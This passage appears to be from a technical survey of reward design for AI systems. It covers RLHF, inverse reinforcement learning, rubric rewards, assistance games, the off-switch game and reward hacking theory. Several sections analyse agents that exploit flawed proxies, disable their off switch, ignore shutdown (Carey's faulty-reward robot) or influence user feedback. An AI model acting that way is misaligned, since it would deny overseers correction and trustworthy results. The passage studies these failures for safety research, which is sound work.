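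### Learned measures for language models

The method spread because programs cannot check much of the work that language models do. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model already trained to predict text and train it to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy.

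Comparisons are useful because writing an ideal answer is often much harder than choosing between two. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two models are asked who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma", the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and a person prefers the second answer. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model can therefore use what the network has already learned about language and facts, and does not have to learn it from a few thousand comparisons. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly.

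In a 2020 experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared a learned reward model with ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. It reported that the reward model predicted people's preferences better than ROUGE did, and that people preferred summaries from a model trained against the reward model to those from one trained against ROUGE. The effect was large enough that, in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that learned from human feedback outperformed one with 12 billion that had only learned to imitate written summaries.

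This is good evidence that a learned measure can beat a crude formula where no checker exists. However, the people comparing the summaries tended to prefer longer ones, and the models' summaries grew to the longest length allowed. The readers may have wanted more detail, or length may merely have made a summary look thorough. The comparisons alone can't show which, because the reward model is fitted to people's choices regardless of their reasons.

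### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Designers could also infer what people want by watching what they do. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose the owner of the vacuum cleaner steers it by hand, cleans square A, then cleans square B and stops. If the machine has no way to put dirt back, this behaviour is optimal under both the dirt count and the clean-square count. An agent that inferred the dirt count would clean the floor properly, but if it were later given a Dump button, it would dump dirt and collect it again to raise the count.

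Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. When there are finitely many states, the reward has to satisfy the following condition for every action *a* that the expert could have taken instead:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state, and I is the identity matrix. P₁ holds the probabilities of moving between states when the expert acts, and Pₐ holds them for action *a*. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who keeps acting as the expert does. The condition therefore requires that no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out, a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because every policy is then equally good. Any other reward that is the same in every state also satisfies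 it.

Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by favouring rewards that were small, mostly zero, and made the expert's action better than the next best by as wide a margin as possible. These rules exclude trivial solutions and can be applied efficiently, but the chosen reward may still not be the one the expert had in mind.

Comparisons are more informative. Suppose the owner watches one clip of the machine standing idle on a clean floor and another of it idle on a dirty floor. The dirt count gives both clips zero, so if the owner consistently prefers the clean floor, the dirt count can't be right. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined, assuming unlimited data. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, comparisons between clips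 of any length determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. Comparisons between complete histories still allow bonuses based on a potential, provided that every starting state has the same potential. These are the harmless hints that Ng, Harada and Russell identified, which leave the best policy unchanged. On this basis, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that comparisons between complete histories determine the best policy, as long as people can observe everything that happens.

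People would reveal less about their preferences if they never made mistakes. If everyone always prefers a spotless floor to a half-clean one, and a half-clean floor to a dirty one, their answers give the order of the options but not how much better one is than another. A machine needs to know these differences to choose between a guaranteed half-clean floor and a gamble on a spotless one. In the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the differences can be estimated from the rate of mistakes.

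These results apply to a single environment. If no clip shows the machine dumping dirt, the comparisons contain no direct information about how to score it. Demonstrations can mislead even about familiar actions. Suppose that Suck works three times in four, and that the true reward is 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, for an average of 0.75. A reward of −1 for success and 6 for failure has the same average, so an expert would behave identically under either. On an improved machine that never fails, an agent with the false reward would lose a point whenever it cleaned a dirty square. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action has even slightly different effects in the new environment, demonstrations in the old one allow its inferred reward to take any value. Asking people to compare a clip of a success with a clip of a failure would expose this particular error.

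All of this assumes that we know how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, meaning whatever process, rational or not, turns the reward into actions. An owner who never vacuums under the bed may not care about the dust there, or may care and keep forgetting. In fact, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. Even a complete record of what the owner does in every situation would therefore be consistent with all of these explanations:

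- The owner wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever the reward.
- The owner wants to perform exactly these actions, and performs them.
- The owner wants to avoid exactly these actions, and always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Once a program describes the behaviour, each of these three explanations adds only a few lines, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Likewise, any sensible account of what people want is about as simple as its reverse, in which they want the opposite and plan against their own wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail, such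 as how much an irrelevant number changes what somebody will pay for chocolate or for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning what people want requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. They note that people must share some of them, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

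This is a serious objection to the hope that enough data will reveal human preferences by itself. The objection is weaker if the designer also assumes something about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry formula, for example, assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one and that their mistakes are random. That rules out a person who wants a dirty floor and always picks the wrong clip. But a designer who uses the formula also has to count every consistent bias as a preference. If raters favour longer summaries only because they look thorough, a reward model fitted this way will give longer summaries a higher reward.

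### AI judges, principles and rubrics

Leike and colleagues expected that some outcomes would be too technical, too long or too slow to appear for people to judge unaided, so they suggested training simpler agents to help. For example, a user training an agent to write novels might rely on other agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The user would train these assistants with reward modelling too. They call this recursive reward modelling, and compare it to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people who report to them. The method requires a complete list of things to assess, because the novel-writing agent might neglect or distort whatever the list omits. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' errors would add up from one level to the next.

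Designers now have language models do much of the judging. In one approach, which the AI company Anthropic made well known in 2022 as constitutional AI, people write principles in ordinary language, such as a preference for the less harmful answer. A language model picks which of two answers follows a principle more closely, and designers train a reward model on its choices. In the original version, the AI judged harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness.

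A rubric divides the judgement into separate items, like an examiner's marking scheme. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question in a set of medical and scientific problems, using a reference answer. Each rubric had 7 to 20 items, labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. A judge model can either check each item separately, with a program then adding up the weights, or read the whole rubric and give one overall score. The score serves as the reward in group relative policy optimisation, which developers also use with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that rubrics can also come from experts or from pairwise comparisons.

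*Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria from experts. Judging for 50 training steps cost about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts.

Weights matter as much in a rubric as in a formula. Suppose a rubric for advice about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 each for explaining two possible causes, and 1 for plain language. An answer that only tells the patient to call an ambulance, in plain language, scores 6 out of 12. An answer that explains both causes in plain language but never mentions an ambulance scores 7. As with the driving reward that penalised collisions too lightly, the worse answer scores higher even if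 the judge checks every item correctly. The judge can also make mistakes, which a model in training may learn to exploit.

Reward models that reason before scoring address errors of this second kind. An ordinary reward model outputs a score directly, while a reasoning one first writes an assessment, in which it might redo a calculation or look for a missing step. Designers can train it with the method for checked answers, by giving it pairs that people have already compared and rewarding it when its verdict matches theirs. Each judgement takes more computing. People can read the assessment when a score looks odd, although the written reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

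All these measures combine learned parts with parts that people write:

| Form of measure | Learned from data | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to human comparisons | The score for each answer | The instructions to the people comparing, and the formula linking scores to choices |
| AI judge with principles | How the judge interprets and applies each principle | The principles |
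| Rubric | Whether an answer meets each item, and the items themselves if a model writes them | The items if experts write them, and usually the weights and the rule for combining them |
| Reward model that reasons first | The assessment and the verdict | The instructions to the judge, and the rule for rewarding it in training |

The written parts are easier to inspect and change. If the vacuum cleaner's owner decides that noise matters, a rubric needs one more line, whereas a reward model fitted to silent clips needs new clips with sound and new comparisons. But someone has to think of noise before adding that line, and the original argument for learning the measure was that people often can't list everything they care about.

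## The case for an objective that stays open to revision

Two groups of researchers argue that no measure should be final, because people can leave things out when they write one. The vacuum cleaner's owner, for example, may not think about noise until the machine starts up at five in the morning. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley want the agent to treat its objective as uncertain and keep learning about it from people. David Silver and Richard Sutton want the agent to pursue measurable results in the world, under a reward that changes in response to users' feedback.

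### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. He credits this model with decades of progress but expects it to become "progressively untenable", because people can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly outside games and puzzles.

Russell argues that more capable machines make the problem worse, which his slides for a Berkeley lecture, *The Future of AI*, summarise as "Smarter AI => worse outcome". An algorithm that picks posts for a social network to maximise clicks can learn what its users like, but it can also raise its score by changing users to make their clicks easier to predict. A more capable algorithm will be better at both. A machine with a fixed objective also has an incentive to stop people from interfering, since interference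 would lower its expected score.

Russell thinks the mistake came from applying a definition of human intelligence to machines. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their own objectives, which is reasonable for people. He would rather build machines whose actions achieve our objectives, and he proposes three principles:

1. The machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences.
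2. The machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour provides the evidence about them.

Behaviour here includes choices, commands, requests and inaction. The second principle makes a difference only if the machine can learn more about the objective as it goes along, because otherwise it could average over the possible objectives and treat the average as fixed. Russell finds it odd that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine has imperfect information about the state of the world, yet kept assuming that it had perfect information about its goal. A program that recommends medical treatments, for example, starts without full information about what a particular patient and family want. Russell keeps the standard model as a special case for tasks where people can write down everything relevant.

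### What happens to whatever the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes part of this argument. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot maximizes an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a content feed. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the real value of the feed is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designer puts only revenue and quality in the objective. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts with little revenue and high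 well-being. The robot might then take it through these stages:

| Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's objective | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the objective and the real value rise together, so early results would reassure the designer. After the second row, further gains on the objective lower the real value, and the last gain of 0.14 lowers it by 1.86.

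Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If any diversity remained, the robot could give some up and use the freed resources to increase revenue. The real value eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the designer listed and whatever algorithm the robot uses, if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, which tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or takes more resources. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof assumes that the robot optimises without limit, so it doesn't show how soon a real system would reach the turning point.

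An objective can also fail by giving a little credit to the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that attach some value to a step on the way to the goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state that earns little. An agent that stays at the intermediate step can average M/20 per step. If each visit to the goal uses up far more than 20 steps, staying at the intermediate step earns more, and the agent never goes to the goal. As with Singh and colleagues' thirst penalty, the agent's behavior depends heavily on the size of the reward for the means.

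Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain on its objective is a real gain, but it would have to preserve a long list of things nobody has written down. Alternatively, the person can check on the robot at regular intervals and either give it a new objective or switch it off.

Checking alone isn't enough. A robot that wastes resources could destroy much of the diversity for a little revenue before the first check, and the only sure way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so helps a listed one. The person lists the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use, and updates the list when other attributes start to bring more. Each new objective then improves the outcome, as long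 as the robot changes the world only a little between checks and doesn't obstruct them.

Combining the remedies works better still. In the first row of the table, an extra point of revenue uses the least budget and an extra point of well-being uses the most. If the designer lists only those two and the robot leaves quality and diversity at 5, the robot does best by moving revenue and well-being to 5 each, and the feed reaches its maximum value of 20. But to choose those two, the designer must know how much well-being there is, which the designer couldn't measure. In practice, updates may also come late. Russell's slides include an exchange in which "FB", apparently Facebook, says it stopped using clicks as its sole objective because they were the wrong objective.

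### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent might also notice the gaps in its objective before a person does. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the agent treat its written reward as evidence about the intended one. The evidence is good for the situations that the designer had in mind and weak elsewhere. Their method has three steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behaviour in a training environment.
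2. The agent considers many candidates for the intended reward. A candidate is more probable if it would give high marks to the behaviour that the written reward produces in training.
3. In a new environment, the agent chooses the plan with the best result under the least favourable of the plausible candidates.

The second step rests on an assumption about designers:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(βV)

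V is the average score, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each candidate is the intended reward. Computing this exactly is impractical because the agent would have to work out the behaviour produced by every other reward the designer might have written. As an approximation, the agent can work out how it would behave in training under the written reward, treat that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and apply inverse reinforcement learning.

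Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner chose to reward the amount of dirt collected, in a home where nothing could put dirt back. Rewarding the number of clean squares would have worked equally well there, so when the agent later gains a Dump button, it should treat both objectives as plausible. In the eight-step shift from the textbook example, cleaning scored 2 on dirt collected and 14 on clean squares, while dumping scored 4 on each. A cautious agent that compared the worst scores would dump, because the worst score is 4 for dumping and 2 for cleaning.

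The two counts cause a problem because they use different scales. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised the general problem and tested several reference points, and the behaviour from training worked best. Measured against an agent that simply cleans, cleaning scores 0 on both counts, while dumping scores +2 on dirt and −10 on clean squares. Dumping's worst score is now −10 and cleaning's is 0, so the cautious agent cleans the floor.

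The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland, where a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer trains the robot on maps of grass and dirt, but the test maps are 5 per cent lava, which the designer forgot to consider when writing the reward. In the harder versions, the robot has no lava detector, only 50 numbers that describe each square. Robots that took the written reward literally drove into lava much more often than robots that used inverse reward design.

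The method also handled a form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed during training, but on some new squares one indicated grass and the other indicated the target. The written reward relied on one sensor, so the literal robot could be drawn to these squares. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors confirmed. All the robots did worse when a program first sorted each square into one of the three familiar terrains, because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target.

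The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, whether it is lava or a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer. The method also needs a candidate reward close to the intended one, and it assumes that designers' errors are random, not systematic.

Later work draws on richer evidence about the intended reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines these rewards. This is easier for designers than writing one reward that suits every environment. Preference-Based Reward Repair, a newer method, uses people's comparisons to correct a written reward.

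### Assistance games

Even if the robot reads a written reward more carefully, the person is still left out of the process once the robot starts work. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes their relationship as a game, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a set of numbers, θ, that describe what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a prior, a probability for each possible θ, which it updates as it sees what the person does.

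In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person and adopts that person's goals. But a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, not adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Watching is also a poor way to learn, because someone making coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare filters are. In an assistance game, the person benefits from what the robot learns, so teaching it can be worthwhile.

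For example, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of both. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the true θ is 0.52:

| What the person makes | Value of those items | What the robot then makes | Value of those items | Total |
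|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A person working alone would do better to make two paperclips. But from that choice, the robot would conclude that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and would make only paperclips. If the person instead chooses an option worth 0.04 less, the robot learns that the two items are worth almost the same, and the person and robot together produce more value.

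Solving such games takes a lot of computing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the task by showing that the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its current beliefs about θ. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the assumption that the person acts perfectly rationally. In their larger games, people still taught, and robots still interpreted people's actions as teaching.

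### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also give a robot a reason to let somebody switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the robot has three choices about a possible action. It can act at once, which includes disabling its switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for a person to allow it or press the switch.

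Suppose a robot thinks an action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value is correct and permits only good actions.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

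Deferring wins because the person's decision carries information that the robot lacks. If the person presses the switch, the action must have been bad, and the robot's own goal is to avoid bad actions. Write U for the value of the action and π(U) for the probability that the person permits it. The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

which is 6 − 0 = 6 here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

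An agent that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring. If it is sure that an action is worth +10, acting yields 10 and waiting for permission yields no more. If there is any chance that the person will wrongly refuse, waiting yields less, and the agent does better by disabling the switch. The agent also has no reason to defer if it models the person's decision as random. If the person permits half of all actions regardless of their value, waiting turns the −2 into −1, which is still worse than switching off.

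### Objections to deference

People make mistakes, and a robot that takes this into account will sometimes overrule them. The table compares the robot above with a more confident one, which gives the same action a 99 per cent chance of being good. Reliability is the chance that the person judges an action correctly, whether it is good or bad.

| | Robot 60% sure the action is good | Robot 99% sure the action is good |
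|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Defer to a person who is always right | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a person who is right 90% of the time | 4.6 | 8.89 |
| Reliability needed for deferring to be best | 57% | 98% |

The same person, who is right nine times in ten, can correct the uncertain robot but not the confident one. In a related result, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people have limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

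Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard some of this as desirable. If a driverless car is taking a toddler to nursery school, it would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch it off on the road. They assume that adults often make mistakes when little is at stake but rarely when a lot is, which makes it easier to justify deferring to them on serious matters. Russell adds that a machine needs a realistic account of how people go wrong. Otherwise it might watch somebody lose at chess and conclude that the person wanted to lose. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such an account can't be inferred from behaviour alone, so the designer has to provide at least part of it.

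The table also shows that the advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot learns. With a perfectly reliable person, it is 6 for the uncertain robot and only 0.2 for the confident one. A supporter can answer that a robot that has correctly learned what people want has little reason to ask, but this answer works only if the robot's confidence is justified. Making the robot doubt everything would not help either. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between a robot that is too sure to accept correction and one that is too unsure to be useful.

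Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered what happens when a programming error gives a robot the wrong reward function. In his basic game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says and whatever it learns about θ. This causes a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of games, which takes 2.5 off the average. The other games can add at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

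An off switch doesn't help if the robot is free to ignore it. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but carrying on is the best choice under both possibilities it considers. The earlier theorems assume that the robot's beliefs are correct given the evidence, so they don't cover this case. Carey points out that an off switch is for cases when every other safeguard has failed, including the one meant to give the robot the right beliefs.

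Carey prefers to build the robot so that it always obeys a shutdown command. The person can then request the safe action and shut down any robot that doesn't take it, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take a route on which nobody can give the command if one is available. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can lead a working robot to shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the shutdown switch slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly increases it.

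Designers could also give the robot a broader prior that allows for a sign error. Carey replies that a robot cannot reason about every possible mistake and set of values. He would rather rely on one small, carefully verified shutdown module than on an entire prior being right. *Human Control* (2023) reviewed the proposals and concluded that no algorithm yet gave systems an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

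Part of the difficulty may come from requiring obedience in all circumstances. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the task relative to particular circumstances, since the right response to a shutdown request differs between them. It also allows an agent to encourage a shutdown request when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. This approach handles the toddler case sensibly, but it doesn't solve the problem of Carey's robot, which would be as wrong about its circumstances as about its reward.

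### Rewards grounded in consequences

Silver and Sutton favour revisable objectives for the opposite reason, because they worry that human judgement holds agents back. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) points out that an expert usually decides whether an answer is good before anybody has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates.

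They would use "grounded" rewards, which come from measuring what happened. An agent that teaches languages could earn reward from exam results, and one that designs materials could earn it from measurements of their strength. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences, such as how a cake tasted after they ate it. An expert's approval of the recipe wouldn't be grounded, because the expert is judging the cake in advance.

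Any single signal would be a poor objective, as the dirt count was. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a system with two levels:

- **The lower level:** The agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward calculated from grounded signals.
- **The upper level:** A neural network decides which signals count and how to combine them. It takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and developers tune it so that users report being satisfied with the results.

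In their example, a user asks for help with getting fitter, and the network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user later reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts how it combines these measures. Suppose the reward at first counts only daily steps, in thousands. The agent recommends long walks late at night, and the user goes from 6,000 steps and eight hours of sleep to 14,000 steps and five hours. The reward has risen from 6 to 14, but the user reports being exhausted. If the network now adds 4 points for each hour of sleep, the old routine scores 38 and the new one 34. The agent might then find that walking at lunchtime instead allows 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep, which scores 42.

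The user had to supply only a few reports, while the agent learned from measurements taken all day. Singh and colleagues similarly searched for the reward that would produce the best results by a separate standard. Here the standard is the user's satisfaction, and the search continues while the agent works.

Silver and Sutton expect this arrangement to correct many misaligned rewards gradually. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine told to maximise the number of paperclips uses all the Earth's resources to make them. Silver and Sutton argue that in their system, signs of human concern would lead to a change in the reward long before that. They argue that people do the same when they see somebody gaming a target and change it. They also expect agents to recognise when their behaviour is causing distress and adapt. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and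 that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

How well this works depends on conditions much like those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Users have to notice the harm and report it before it becomes serious. They would notice exhaustion within days, but they might feel fine for years on a diet that damages the heart. The agent must also not influence the feedback, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has criticised the proposal partly because an agent might learn to do so.

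Russell's design handles correction better, at least on paper, because his robot treats a correction as evidence about the goal it already has. Silver and Sutton's agent pursues whatever reward the network currently calculates, so unless somebody builds it in, the agent lacks the uncertainty that makes deferring worthwhile in the off-switch game. Their proposal is easier to build with present methods, since it needs only a reward network, measurements and user reports, whereas an assistance game needs a prior over everything a person might want.

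## The case for limiting how hard any measure is optimised

The proposals so far all aim to give the agent a better measure. Some researchers doubt that any practical measure will stay reliable if an agent optimises it hard enough, so they would also limit how hard the agent optimises it. In the eight-step shift, the cleaner and the dumper had equal dirt counts for the first four steps, and the count became misleading only when the dumper kept raising it. A machine that stayed close to the way people normally vacuum would never have reached that point.

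Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that optimising a measure harder can make it less reliable. People want many things from an output, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and every measure compresses them into a simple score. Very different outputs can then score the same, as when a flawed checker gives full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Early in training, a higher score usually means better work, but harder optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual outputs, where the score is least reliable. Wang and colleagues apply this argument to human raters, AI judges and verifiers.

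### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could optimise a proxy with no risk at all. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from π to π′ then improves the proxy and worsens the real result, or the reverse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no gain on the proxy can ever do harm.

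Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room fully or leave it, because any gain on that proxy is worth at least 1 and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1.

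This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room with a probability of 50 per cent. If it raises the probability to 60 per cent for the attic and lowers it to 30 per cent for the kitchen, the proxy rises by 0.1 and the real value falls by 0.1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every finite environment. Over all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, a proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return and so no guidance, or if both rank all policies identically.

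The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here F(*s*, *a*) is the visit count, the expected number of times the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. A policy's visit counts are the coordinates of a point, and each reward defines a direction in which return rises. If two rewards define different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Stochastic policies can vary their action probabilities by any amount, so one of them lies at the end of that step.

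Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues considered policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, and policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Both sets still allow small steps in every direction, so the theorem still applies. It doesn't apply to a finite set, such as the robot's eight possible cleaning plans. Because the plans have gaps between them, a designer can turn the arrow until two of them tie without reversing the order of any others. Every reward then has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. A designer who doesn't know the true reward still can't tell which proxy is safe.

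*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world. For these agents, a safe model may not exist even when the set of policies is finite, although a weaker guarantee holds if the agent plans only a limited distance ahead.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise a reward must limit either the available policies or the optimisation. They also admit that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy scores badly on the proxy but does very well on the true objective. A dishwashing robot that neglected the dishes but solved climate change would fit this description, yet designers don't need to worry about the robot missing that policy. A hackable proxy may also never cause hacking, because training may never reach the policies that exploit it. The theorem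 rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't establish how strict a designer's limits need to be.

### A charge for leaving the reference policy

The most common form of restraint is the penalty that developers use when they train language models on a reward model. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that without it the policy may drift away from the reference policy and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

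KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sum runs over all outputs *y*. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. Training then tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *r*(*y*) is the proxy score and β sets the price of moving away. The best policy has an exact form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

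Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference policy produces a worthless exploit with probability 0.001, and the reward model scores it 10. All other outputs are ordinary and score 1. The formula multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(9/β). When β = 2, this factor is about 90, and the exploit's probability rises to about 8 per cent. Lowering β to 1 increases the factor to about 8,100 and the probability to about 89 per cent.

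Halving β from 2 to 1 makes such a difference because it brings the penalty for relying on the exploit below the gain in score. Moving to a policy that uses the exploit 89 per cent of the time raises the average score by 8.0 and has a KL divergence of 5.8. The penalty for that move is 5.8 at β = 1 but 11.6 at β = 2, so at β = 2 the best policy moves much less. A designer who doesn't know that the exploit exists, or how highly the reward model scores it, can't work out in advance whether a given β is large enough to prevent heavy use of it.

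The penalty also limits good outputs. If the rare output deserved its score of 10, the policy would still produce it only 8 per cent of the time at β = 2.

### Sampling from the top of the reference policy

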